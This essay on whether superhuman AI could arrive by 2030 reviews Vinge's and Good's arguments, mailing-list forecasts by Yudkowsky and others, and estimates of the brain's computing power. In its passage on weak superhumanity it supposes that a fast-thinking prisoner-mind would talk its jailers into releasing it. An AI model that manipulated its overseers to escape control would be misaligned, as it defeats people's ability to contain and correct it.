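# Could greater-than-human machine intelligence arrive by 2030? The arguments for and against

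## What the claim about 2030 says

Greater-than-human machine intelligence, also called superhuman AI or superintelligence, would outperform the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People have predicted such a machine since the early decades of electronic computing. One of the best-known predictions with a date comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer. In March 1993, at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, he forecast that it would arrive between 2005 and 2030, a range that now has four years left. Around the turn of the century, futurists and programmers argued over his forecast, often on internet mailing lists. They disagreed about whether computers would be fast enough, whether anyone had to understand the brain first, and how quickly a machine could improve itself.

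### The range of years

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he believed greater-than-human intelligence would be created within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years. The deadline in a forecast of "thirty years from now" moves with the calendar, so the forecast can never be proved wrong. Vinge therefore gave specific years, writing, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

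The two versions set deadlines nearly eight years apart. Thirty years from the symposium ended in March 2023, with no such machine in existence, while the calendar range runs to the end of 2030. Ten years after writing the essay, Vinge added notes to it, printed with it in Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (2013), in which he said the calendar range was still reasonable.

Vinge's word "surprised" does not specify a probability. One person might be surprised by an event he gave a one-in-five chance, another only by an event he gave a one-in-fifty chance, and Vinge did not say which he was. Read literally, the sentence also covers only when the event would happen if it happens at all, and Vinge allowed that it might never happen. But just before that sentence he plainly stated his belief that it would happen, so it seems fair to count it against him if 2030 ends without the event. The event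 did not happen before 2005, as he expected, but this earns him little credit because predicting that something very hard will not happen within twelve years requires no theory of intelligence.

"By 2030" can mean before 1 January 2030 or by the end of that year, and forecasters often do not say which they mean. Here it means on or before 31 December 2030. This matches Vinge's range, which includes all of 2030 because he wrote "after 2030". From early December 2026, the first meaning leaves about 37 months and the second about 49, roughly a third more time.

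### Four routes and one argument

Vinge saw four ways to reach greater-than-human intelligence. Researchers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. The link between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman. And biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. He called the network and interface routes intelligence amplification, because they use computers to raise human ability instead of building a separate machine mind. Vinge thought this was very likely much easier than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in the human brain.

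Any of the four routes would fulfill Vinge's forecast, so it is broader than the question of machine intelligence. A scientist whose implants made her more intelligent than any unaided human would count, though she would not be a machine. Vinge also did not think high test scores were enough. He remarked in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test in existence, yet he still placed the event at least twelve years ahead.

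For machines, his argument comes down to three premises:

1. Computer hardware goes on improving at roughly the pace of the preceding decades.
2. Once hardware is as powerful as a human brain, or substantially more powerful, people find the software for human-level AI, meaning a machine that does practically all intellectual work about as well as a capable person.
3. Machines more intelligent than people follow soon after.

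Only the premise about hardware involves a timescale, and Vinge wrote that he based the forecast largely on that trend. The forecast also assumes that nobody halts development. Vinge argued that every advance in automation gives such an advantage in business, war and even art that a government which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

Vinge came to doubt the software premise most. His 2003 notes gave what he considered the best argument against the whole idea, which he had left out of the original essay. People might have all the computing power they need and still be unable to organise the parts into anything that behaves in a superhuman way. In 1993 he offered little support for the step from human-level machines to better ones, saying only that there was "little doubt" about it, though the reasoning behind that step is older than his essay.

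### Good's intelligence explosion

Irving John Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He held that human survival depended on building one early.

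Suppose people build an ultraintelligent machine. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine would be far better at it than people are. Since people were able to design this machine, it should be able to design a better one, which could design a better one still, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

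If one accepts the definition, it is hard to deny that the machine could improve on itself at least once, unless it is already close to some limit. An intelligence explosion also requires each gain in design ability to outpace the growing difficulty of the next improvement, which the definition does not guarantee. The argument describes what follows once the machine exists and gives no estimate of how long people will need to build it.

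Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. According to his note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he completed a first draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964, so he was allowing some 36 or 37 years. Vinge allowed not quite 38, counting from March 1993 to the end of 2030. Platt's thirty years of unfulfilled claims, counted back from 1993, begin in 1963, the year of Good's draft. The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. One miss does not refute "more probable than not", and it doesn't affect the explosion argument. But Good knew computers well, having helped to build and program one of the earliest electronic ones. If his estimate could be wrong by decades, the step that needs scrutiny is the one from today's machines to the first ultraintelligent one.

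Good was badly wrong about when the first ultraintelligent machine would arrive, but he did much better on how it would be built. He expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and the leading AI systems of 2026 are very large artificial neural networks. IBM had asked him in 1960 to evaluate the Perceptron, an early learning machine made of simulated neurons, and Barrat traces the 1965 paper partly to that work in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

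### Faster minds and better minds

"Greater than human" can mean two things, which Vinge called weak and strong superhumanity. Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind that runs faster. Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers, so that a year of his thought takes about half a minute of their time. Such a prisoner would surely talk his way out. Strong superhumanity is a mind that is better in kind. Vinge admitted that he could hardly describe one, so he used a dog to illustrate the difference. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. At the prisoner's rate, those years would pass in about nine hours, and the mind would still be a dog's. To get something else, the dog's mind would have to be rewired before it was sped up.

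The difference affects how to judge the forecast. A machine might have all the abilities of a competent civil engineer, but no others, and think a thousand times faster. It would be human-level AI, and also weakly superhuman, because it could do a 2,000-hour working year in two hours. It would not be strongly superhuman, because it could never solve a problem that needs an idea the engineer would never have had. It would probably outperform even the most able people where the work is mainly limited by time, but not on the deepest problems of mathematics. Two careful judges could therefore disagree at the end of 2030 about whether the machine outperforms the best humans at practically all intellectual work, and so about whether Vinge had been right.

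Vinge would have called the machine weakly superhuman. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence was about a mind that was merely faster, and that strong superhumanity was the better guide to what would follow. Excellence at a single task does not meet any of these definitions. Chess programs could already beat almost every human player in 1993, as he noted, but they could do nothing else.

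### Three questions with one date

People who argue about 2030 may be arguing about when a machine will match a capable person, when one will exceed the best people, or when the world will visibly change as a result. Vinge's range is for the second event, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He called that event the Singularity because he thought predictions would fail at that point and people would have to discard their old models of the future.

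The distinction between human-level and superhuman machines hardly matters in Vinge's 1993 essay, because he expected the second to follow the first shortly. He asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after that, and answered that the human era would be over. By 2003 he was less sure of the pace. In his notes he contrasted a "hard takeoff", in which the passage to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, with a "soft takeoff", which takes decades and perhaps more than a century. If takeoff is soft, a machine could match people in 2029 and the world of 2040 could still look fairly familiar.

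Economic changes could also come before greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge expected to see symptoms beforehand, including automation that replaces higher and higher-level jobs. Such changes could be obvious while machines still failed at things that any capable person can do. So steady employment figures are poor evidence that machines are weak, and a machine's success in some science gives little reason to expect an economic upheaval soon.

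The word "Singularity" has added to the confusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI who became one of the main figures in the dispute, complained about it in a letter that the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* published in March 2000. According to Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What is the singularity?*, people had begun to use the word for any futuristic graph that goes to infinity. One such graph showed world population reaching infinity in 2029, which is very near the last year in Vinge's range but has nothing to do with intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses "Singularity" for a later stage of technological growth, with its own date.

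### Where people argued about it

Much of the early argument took place on the Extropians mailing list. The list belonged to the Extropy Institute, which Max More and Tom Bell founded in 1990 to promote discussion of emerging technologies, life extension and the future, according to the institute's *Support our future*. More (1999) recalled in *Re: Nextropians* that the list began in 1991 or 1992. Vinge himself took part in a discussion there, which the economist Robin Hanson records in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Hanson asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea; 13 did, and Vinge replied to them. For two weeks in September 1998, anyone could join the discussion on the list. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) praised the members' intelligence but relayed long-standing complaints that they said too little about what to do now and posted too much low-quality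 material. He was setting up a separate list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. Such people were prominent in the dispute, and their hopes are worth keeping in mind when reading the dates they predicted.

Yudkowsky's next mailing list, SL4, sent its first message on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community*. The name stands for "shock level 4", his label for the most startling ideas about future technology. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) told newcomers that he ran it as a "topic focus" list and preferred advanced subjects to the basics. An early subscriber recalls in *my recollection of how this all got started* that the big subject was artificial general intelligence, and whether it would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous.

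Also in 2000, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It planned to write a "seed AI", a program not yet at human level that would rewrite and improve itself. Its director, Emerson (2004), explained in *The SIAI Voice* that the institute expected AI to arrive before brain-computer interfaces and to be easier for a small organisation to advance, whereas Vinge had thought intelligence amplification would be easier. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants all AI development to stop until someone has worked out how to align such systems with human interests. Kurzweil had his own website, KurzweilAI.net, which carried his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*.

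## The dates proposed around 2000 and the reasons given

Members of these lists dated the Singularity, in Vinge's sense, anywhere from 2006 to the middle of the century. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, gives 2035 as the usual guess in the late 1990s and supports it with the falling price of computing. It estimates that the computers one could buy in 1998 for the cost of hiring an engineer had about a fifty-thousandth of the raw power of a human brain, and that power per dollar doubled roughly every two years. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 32 years from 1998, which gives a date of 2030, five years earlier than the usual guess.

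In his March 2000 letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, Yudkowsky called the 2035 estimate obsolete "on both counts", meaning the trend in computing power and the amount that human intelligence requires. His own dates were much earlier, and he reached them by several arguments.

### How Yudkowsky came to 2008

In November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996) announced in *Sites* a web essay called "Staring Into the Singularity". Later copies of the essay include a calculation of the date 2021, based on the speed of computers, the time that speed takes to double and the raw power of the brain. He may have added the figure after 1996. A commenter on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find no version older than one Yudkowsky updated in 2000.

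By October 1997 Yudkowsky thought 2008 the most probable year, based on how predictions had changed. He reckoned that between 1980 and 1995 the expected date had moved from 2035 to 2020, a year earlier for every year that passed. The remaining wait therefore shrank by two years annually. It was 25 years in 1995, so it would run out about twelve and a half years later, around 2008. He called this his "oddest calculating method yet" and admitted that he found it strangely compelling.

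Yudkowsky's argument is partly right, because a forecaster who can foresee that new evidence will keep moving his estimate earlier should move it at once. But the argument holds only if predictions keep drifting earlier, and Yudkowsky gave no reason why they should. Predictions can also drift because enthusiasts copy one another, in which case the drift is not evidence about machines.

In the same post, Yudkowsky expected several years to pass before big money went into the effort, then gave two-to-one odds that the Singularity or the death of the world would follow within two years. Investors have now been putting very large sums into AI for more than two years, and neither has happened.

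In January 2001 a list member, Jim Fehlinger, asked him about the moving date. Fehlinger remembered 2035, then 2025 and now 2008, and wanted to know whether Yudkowsky was counting on a breakthrough in software or in hardware. Yudkowsky replied that his range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed ridiculously late. He gave four reasons for the change:

1. He no longer pictured the whole human race pooling its computing power, programming skill and augmented intelligence to build the first seed AI. He believed he had worked out how to build one himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers.
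2. He had cut his estimate of the computing power needed by three or four orders of magnitude. The brain's components run at only about 200 cycles a second, so he thought it used most of its enormous parallel capacity for work that a fast processor could do one step at a time.
3. Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom, had moved much faster than he expected. To a lesser extent, so had cognitive science, commercial AI and the spread of the idea of the Singularity.
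4. He had stopped asking how absurd it was to imagine himself drawing a state pension, and started asking when he had to do something if he wanted to do it before the Singularity.

The saving in computing power could have produced the new date on its own. If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold saving brings the old estimate of 2035 forward by about 20 years, to 2015, and a ten-thousandfold saving brings it forward by about 27, to 2008. A year later, Yudkowsky called 2008 to 2015 the most likely range, though he did not set out this calculation in either post.

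The pension reason concerns when to be ready and is not evidence about when the machines will arrive. People can plan for an earlier date than the one they expect, just as they leave for the airport before the plane takes off. The reason he put first was the design for a seed AI, but no such machine came of it. He had also already reached 2008 in 1997, from the drift in predictions, which is not among the four reasons. Since he kept the date while changing the argument for it, he may have settled on the date before finding these reasons.

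Some of the years that people associate with Yudkowsky were targets rather than forecasts. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set 2010 as the target for completing a seed AI and preferred 2005, but he said that this was not the most likely date. He treated 2010 as a deadline because he feared that nanotechnology would give someone the means to wipe out humanity, and he wanted AI to arrive first. He wrote that he would be overjoyed to have until 2020.

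Yudkowsky was most confident in July 2001. He had told the list that anyone under forty had a "cast-iron guarantee" of not dying of old age, and a member who posted as Reason objected that this sounded like faith in technology. Yudkowsky answered that if something unexpected went wrong, the Singularity would slip to 2020. He said he could not give 2030 any real probability. The coming technologies might kill people or save them, but "it'll be all over, one way or the other, before 2030".

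In October, Yudkowsky gave a 90% probability that the Singularity would arrive between 2005 and 2020, and said he would extend the range to 2025 if nobody organised a drive for it. He called a date of 2050 "absurd" unless there was a nuclear war or a violent revolt against technology. In January 2002, Smigrodzki (2002) asked in *When Singularity?* whether he had changed his mind since the previous year. Yudkowsky again gave 2005 to 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely. He later explained that 2008 to 2015 had been his real guess, and that he had widened the range at both ends until the years outside it seemed improbable.

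Both 2020 and 2025 have passed. A forecaster who says "nine-tenths" should be wrong one time in ten, so this miss alone does not prove he was overconfident. It is harder to defend his view that the later dates were not worth planning for, even as a side project. The July statement has until the end of 2029 to come true. It is also easier to satisfy than Vinge's, because human extinction would count.

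Yudkowsky has since disowned these writings. He asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and on his website he calls everything dated 2002 or earlier completely obsolete. It would be unfair to quote his forecast of 2008 as though he still defended it, but it remains part of his forecasting record. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* counts the early dates as part of that record, and argues that Yudkowsky has made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career.

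### Dates from 2006 to 2050

Smigrodzki had also mentioned a Singularity in 2006, and Yudkowsky replied that he knew of only one person who predicted it, Dan Clemmensen. In *Re: We're stuck with each other*, Clemmensen (2002) confirmed the prediction but told people to be careful with it. He called the year "arbitrary". In 1996 he had said that the Singularity would come within ten years, which meant by 2006. He still believed he was right, and said that, as far as he knew, everyone else who had changed a prediction had moved it earlier, towards his. Three days before, however, Yudkowsky had made 2008 the early end of his most likely range, which is if anything a move later.

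Clemmensen described two ways the Singularity might happen. If exponential change drives it, most people will see nothing unusual until it is nearly upon them. Alternatively, the world's computers may already form a rich enough base for a superintelligence, with a single breakthrough missing. An individual or a small group could then bring it about without warning, and the breakthrough needed gets smaller as the computers improve. In either case, the lack of visible signs in 2002 did not count against 2006, but the same is true of every other year, so neither account supports 2006 in particular. Clemmensen partly conceded this when he called 2006 a guess that was "not completely ridiculous".

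Bradbury (2002), in *Singularity and AIs*, preferred 2016 because he expected small groups to have brain-equivalent computers between 2010 and 2015. He accepted that IBM's planned Blue Gene supercomputer might have the power of a human brain before 2006, but it would fill a room. A mind running on it could improve its own software, perhaps by a factor of ten or a hundred. It would then need people to supply better hardware before it could improve further, unless machines could by then manufacture whatever it designed. Bradbury, a list member who followed genomics closely, thought people who knew what to look for would foresee greater-than-human intelligence, since processor speed, data storage and bandwidth were all following fairly predictable curves. Jumps seemed to occur near the beginning of such curves, as when a company used robots to study protein interactions and finished a third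 of yeast's within two years.

Eugene Leitl told Bradbury that he was "waaay too optimistic" about small groups. Leitl wrote that nobody knew how much of a biological brain a given computer could match, and that knowing this would not mean they could write the program. Yet he saw no serious barrier to growth once a superintelligence existed, because it would be very good at manipulating matter and many chip factories already ran with few people. Leitl was more pessimistic than Bradbury about reaching human level but more optimistic about what would come next, a difference that a single forecast date would not show.

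Leitl gave his own date in October 2000 while arguing with Andrew Lias, who thought it foolish to assert any date. In *Re: Eliezer S. Yudkowsky's whopper*, Leitl (2000) put the most likely date slightly after 2020 and said he would be genuinely surprised if the Singularity had not happened before 2050. He assumed that no major war or similar disaster would strike in the meantime.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), written in 1997, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated separately when the hardware and software would be ready. He expected the best supercomputers to match the brain between 2004 and 2024, depending on the brain's computing power and how fast computers improved. AI laboratories might wait up to ten more years for machines of that capacity. For the software, he expected neuroscientists to learn enough about the brain's basic principles by 2012, about fifteen years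 away, though he called this a wild guess. He expected superintelligence soon after human-level AI. The latest hardware date, 2024 plus ten years, is 2034, close to the limit he gave in his abstract, the first third of the century.

Bostrom wrote in a 2008 postscript that this was not a forecast. He had outlined "the case for" superintelligence by about 2033, but one could also outline a case against, and all things considered he put the probability at less than 50 per cent. In an earlier postscript, he reported that by October 2005 the fastest supercomputer had passed his lower estimate of the brain's computing power, within the period he had predicted, but that general AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough.

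Ray Kurzweil predicted in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He has also bet that a machine will pass the Turing test by that year. The list members, by contrast, were predicting when machines would surpass human intelligence.

| Who | When they wrote | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | October 1997 | 2008 most probable; by 2025 |
| Yudkowsky | January 2001 | 2008; range up to 2020 |
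| Yudkowsky | January 2002 | 2005–2020; more likely 2008–2015 |
| Clemmensen | 1996, repeated in 2002 | Within ten years, so 2006 |
| Bradbury | January 2002 | 2016 |
| Leitl | October 2000 | Most likely slightly after 2020; surprised if not before 2050 |
| Lias | October 2000 | Declined to give one |
| Bostrom | 1997, with a postscript in 2008 | A case for about 2033; under 50 per cent by then |
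| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2029, for human-level AI |

Everyone in the table who expected the event before 2020 was wrong. The people whose dates could still prove right allowed more time or made a weaker claim.

The Singularitarians, for whom Yudkowsky had set up a separate list, treated 2030 as close to an outer limit. Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ* reported that their answers all fell between the time of writing and about 2030, with 2005 to 2010 as the earliest period for a hard takeoff. Most of them agreed that if nothing had happened by 2030, a disaster had probably prevented it. By explaining a missed deadline this way, they left almost no room for the possibility that they had misjudged the difficulty, which would be the obvious conclusion if 2030 passed with no takeoff and civilisation intact.

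### Whether anyone could give a date

Lias argued that technological forecasters had both overestimated and underestimated progress. Science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century expected colonies on the Moon by 2000, but none of them imagined that computers would be anything but gigantic. Researchers hoping for human-like AI had so often given confident dates that proved wrong that many outsiders treated the field as a joke. Lias wrote that the explosion of intelligence might come by 2020, in 2520, or tomorrow if some obscure line of research succeeded.

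Leitl thought this too harsh. He argued that people can assign probabilities without knowing a date, and that the three examples were not equally likely. He considered tomorrow extremely improbable and put the peak probability well before 2520. This seems right. Someone who doesn't know what might speed up or delay a technology has reason to spread their probability over more years, but a wide spread is still an estimate. However, Leitl did not explain how he arrived at a peak just after 2020.

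The next day Lias agreed with most of it. He had chosen tomorrow and 2520 as deliberate extremes on either side of 2020, and he too would be surprised if the Singularity had not come before 2050. But, following Vinge, he cautioned that if the brain turned out to be five or six orders of magnitude more complex than people supposed, copying its intelligence might be possible in principle but never achievable in practice. Lias had private guesses but would not stake his reputation on them in public, and even "sometime in the 21st century" seemed risky to him. He compared people who give dates for the Singularity to evangelicals who give dates for the Rapture, because once the date passes, nobody listens to anything else they have to say.

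This shifted the argument from what anyone could know to what it was prudent to announce. Yudkowsky had no sympathy with the prudent view. A year later, Leitl joked that a forecaster who says 2040 or 2050 can escape embarrassment by retiring to an old people's home or a flask of liquid nitrogen. He had made the same joke in 2000 about his own date of 2050. Yudkowsky replied seriously that fear of looking foolish leads people to plan for 2040 when nearly all the probability lies earlier. "If I'm wrong, I'm wrong," he added. He was wrong about the date, but the mistake hurt his reputation less than Lias would have predicted. He went on to become one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, though his critics still bring up the dates.

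In July 2001, when Reason asked for numerical and factual arguments on either side, Yudkowsky asked what good they would do. He argued that if the figures leave so much slack that one can prove anything by choosing among them, mathematical projection is the wrong method for the question. He relied on his feel for the technologies, from which he judged that most of the race was already over.

The criticism of projections is a good one. Bostrom's range for hardware alone covered twenty years, and he called his figure for neuroscience a wild guess. But this uncertainty ought to make a forecaster less confident, and Yudkowsky used it to set the numbers aside and then gave a near-guarantee. A feel for technology is also uncertain, and it is harder for anyone else to check. Bostrom drew the better conclusion in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000), where he wrote that in the absence of evidence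 one should not rule out an early arrival or a very late one.

Yudkowsky repeated the criticism in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay of December 2021, but without his earlier certainty. He treats the date of human-level AI as the product of three factors, and ignorance of any one of them is enough to spoil the prediction. One can try to extrapolate the supply of computing power from a graph, but not the other factors, which include progress in understanding cognition and algorithms. By that standard, his own predicted dates of 2008 and 2021 fail, as do everyone else's.

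By January 2002 even Leitl sounded less sure that proposing dates was useful. When Bradbury said that 2016 was a better date than 2006, Leitl replied that he could as well roll dice. He was not necessarily contradicting himself, since a person can think that the probability peaks somewhere after 2020 and also that nobody has the evidence to choose between two particular years a decade apart.

### What had to come first

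Much of the spread in the dates comes from disagreement about what a superhuman machine requires. The most demanding position would require fast enough hardware, detailed knowledge of how the brain works, and help from computers with the research, because people could not finish it unaided. Each writer accepted some of these conditions and rejected or ignored others.

Bostrom came closest to the full combination. He proposed getting the software by studying the brain, so he needed both the hardware and the neuroscience. He expected faster computers to help neuroscientists run larger simulations, but he listed this as one of several improvements in their tools, not a requirement. He also thought there were other ways to write the software.

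Before 2001 Yudkowsky had expected a great deal of help to come first, from pooled computing power and people with augmented intelligence. *The Plan to Singularity* describes a more modest kind of help. He argued that no part of the human brain evolved for reading computer code, so a programmer is like a blind painter. An early AI could work as an intelligent debugger, and the money it saved would create an industry with reasons to improve it. After he founded his institute in July 2000, he added a note that this industry might be unnecessary, because a private team could perhaps build the seed AI alone. Dropping the outside help allowed him to propose such an early date.

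In a 1996 paper, which Broderick (2002) recovered and reposted in *Paths to the Singularity*, Clemmensen proposed that the first superhuman intelligence would be a partnership between one or more people and a computer system. The people would set goals, recognise patterns and make decisions, while the computer would store and retrieve information, do calculations and show the results as moving pictures, much as a flight simulator does. The people would respond using a joystick and a microphone. He liked this route because it needed no conceptual breakthrough in neuroscience or the study of cognition, and because each piece would be useful straight away. He thought existing hardware was probably sufficient and that the software was the hard part. Someone who held these views could reasonably expect a result within ten years.

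Bradbury and Leitl cared most about hardware. Bradbury thought it limited how far a machine could improve itself after reaching human level, while Leitl thought that reaching that level would arguably take circuits built from molecules. Worley thought software was the key, and that computing power mattered mainly because it determined when a hard takeoff became possible. In May 2001 Fehlinger, who had asked Yudkowsky about 2008, doubted that anyone could yet make a "straight hardware comparison" with the brain without begging a lot of questions.

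The disputed conditions are therefore fast hardware, detailed knowledge of the brain, research help from computers, and the speed at which a machine could improve itself. The first three affect when human-level AI arrives, and the fourth determines how long after that a superhuman machine would take to arrive. Bradbury and Leitl show that someone can be pessimistic about one of these timings and optimistic about the other.

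## Whether fast hardware is necessary, and whether it is enough

Vinge's argument for machines starts from hardware. He wrote that it is "probably foolish" to expect anyone to create human-level intelligence until computers are as powerful as a human brain. He allowed that weaker hardware might support a human-like mind if its makers accepted that it would think slowly, but he called this far-fetched. He thought it much more likely that programmers would make many false starts, so the first such machine would come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

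The exception is sounder than he made it seem. Given enough memory, a slow computer can run any program that a fast one can, but it takes longer. Slow hardware makes it impractical to wait for the answer or to try thousands of programs in search of one that works. The brain's speed is therefore a convenient benchmark, but the theory of computing doesn't make it a minimum. Predicting a date from this benchmark also requires an estimate of the brain's speed.

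### Estimates of the brain's computing power

The simplest estimate is one that Kurzweil gave in 2001. He took 10¹¹ neurons (a hundred billion), gave each one 10³ connections, and assumed that each connection performs 200 operations a second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

This estimate assumes that every connection does useful work at top speed all the time. Most neurons fire far less often than 200 times a second, so the figure may be much too high. But it could be too low if slower chemical changes inside neurons do important computing of their own.

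The roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate on the work the brain does rather than the number of its parts. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because scientists understood its computations better than those of any other part of the brain. He estimated how much computing a machine would need to do the retina's job, then scaled that up to the whole brain to get about 10¹³ operations a second. Kurzweil's figure is 2,000 times higher. Moravec's method avoids counting idle connections, but it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina does.

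Specialists disagreed even more widely. In August 1992, the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Vinge reported that most participants agreed with Moravec that computers were 10 to 40 years from matching the brain's raw power, which they would then reach between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's own range of 2005 to 2030 falls within that. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case computers might be as much as 10 billion times less powerful than the brain. A large computer of 1992 performed something like 10¹¹ operations a second, so the first minority's estimate implies at most 10¹⁴ for the brain, and the second's implies as much as 10²¹.

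Vinge accepted that the Singularity might never happen if the pessimists were right. In that case, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed for further improvement.

Yudkowsky based his January 2001 cut of three or four orders of magnitude on the slowness of neurons. The brain takes about 200 steps a second, or only about a hundred in half a second, so it has to do an enormous number of things at once. He compared this to running a spreadsheet on a processor with 200 cycles a second, which would need a massive amount of parallel hardware even though the sums are easy.

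Applying Yudkowsky's discount to Kurzweil's figure gives between 2 × 10¹² and 2 × 10¹³ operations a second, a range that includes Moravec's 10¹³. The estimates probably agree because Moravec's method already leaves out much of the parallel activity that Yudkowsky considered wasteful. Applying the discount to Moravec's figure too would therefore count the same saving twice. If the lower end of the range is right, a thousand ordinary PCs of the time, each doing about two billion operations a second, would have matched a brain. This helps explain why Yudkowsky thought he could build a seed AI on a cluster of them.

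The weak point in Yudkowsky's argument is that he gave no measurement of how much work a fast processor would save. It saves work only where the brain uses many neurons to carry out steps that must happen in sequence. Where the brain processes a lot of data at once, as in vision, the processor must perform all the same operations.

Leitl used vision to make this case a year later. A list member, Samantha Atkins, had called software the main bottleneck, and Leitl replied that there was "a very real hardware problem" too. A machine that controls a factory process has to see and react within about 20 milliseconds. In that time, a processor doing two billion operations a second completes 40 million. If the machine's cameras supply two million pixels, that is 20 operations per pixel, which is very little for recognising anything. Leitl also wanted such programs to evolve, and he thought the extra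 layer of software this required could easily make them a hundred times slower, leaving one operation for every five pixels.

He also thought operations per second were a poor measure of a computer. Leitl told Bradbury that the first bottleneck was how quickly a processor could fetch data from memory, and that another was circuitry that could not rearrange itself to suit the task. Computers' scores on practical benchmarks did not keep pace with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Leitl called for "dramatic shifts" in both hardware and software, including molecular circuits that could evolve.

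Leitl was right about memory, since a large language model has to read billions of stored numbers to produce each word, and the processor often sits idle until they arrive. AI chips therefore come with very fast memory close to the processor. But the models of 2026 run on fixed circuitry and keep what they learn in the stored numbers, so he was wrong about the circuits.

### When machines reached these speeds

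The fastest supercomputers passed most of these estimates between 1999 and 2013, according to the TOP500 ranking, which times them on a standard linear algebra problem.

| Estimate of the brain | Operations a second | Year the fastest supercomputer passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, less four orders of magnitude | 2 × 10¹² | 1999 |
| Moravec | 10¹³ | 2002 |
| Kurzweil, less three orders of magnitude | 2 × 10¹³ | 2002 |
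| Optimists at the 1992 workshop | Up to 10¹⁴ | 2005 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2013 |
| Pessimists at the 1992 workshop | Up to 10²¹ | Not by 2026 |

The largest AI data centres of 2026 reach roughly 10²¹ operations a second in total, but with much less precise arithmetic than the ranking requires.

Human-level AI did not immediately follow any of these dates. Japan's Earth Simulator passed Moravec's figure in 2002, and scientists used it to model the climate. When China's Tianhe-2 passed Kurzweil's in 2013, the best AI programs could label photographs but could not hold a sensible conversation. Bostrom had allowed laboratories up to ten years with adequate hardware to reach human-level AI. No AI program came close to human level in the ten years after 2002. Ten years after 2013, OpenAI released GPT-4, which could converse and pass professional exams but could not do most people's jobs.

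This test is slightly unfair because AI researchers rarely had the world's fastest computer to themselves. Kurzweil, who cared more about price, predicted in 2001 that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain in 2023. A graphics card that cost about that much in 2023 delivered roughly a hundredth of his estimate for the brain, even in low-precision arithmetic.

Vinge conceded in his 2003 notes that hardware might not be enough, and he described how the software could fail. Software engineering might prove inadequate for the increasingly large projects people attempted, and no one might master the biological models that could allow people to teach a machine or grow one as an embryo grows. He half-jokingly proposed a "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware, so each tenfold increase in computing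 power would add the same fixed amount of improvement.

Vinge recommended watching progress in large software projects and in applying biological ideas to massively parallel systems. The biological approach is the one that succeeded. Neural networks run on thousands of processors at once and learn from data, so engineers do not have to write out the behaviour they want.

Kurzweil agreed in his 2005 book that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient", and he expected reverse engineering of the brain to supply the software. Yet he seems to have calculated his date for the Singularity, 2045, from hardware alone. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he put the combined power of all living human brains at 10²⁶ operations a second. He expected the computers produced each year to add about that much in the early 2030s and a billion times as much by the mid-2040s. AI Impacts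 objects that Kurzweil does not explain why a billionfold excess should be the turning point. Kurzweil also said that knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially, but he did not work out whether enough of it would be available by the time the hardware was ready.

### Running a mind and training one

All these estimates concern the speed needed to run a finished mind. Neural networks have made it more important to know how much computing it takes to produce one. A network's parameters start as random numbers, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the network performs well. The total number of operations this takes is called the training compute, and it is vastly larger than the number needed to produce a single answer.

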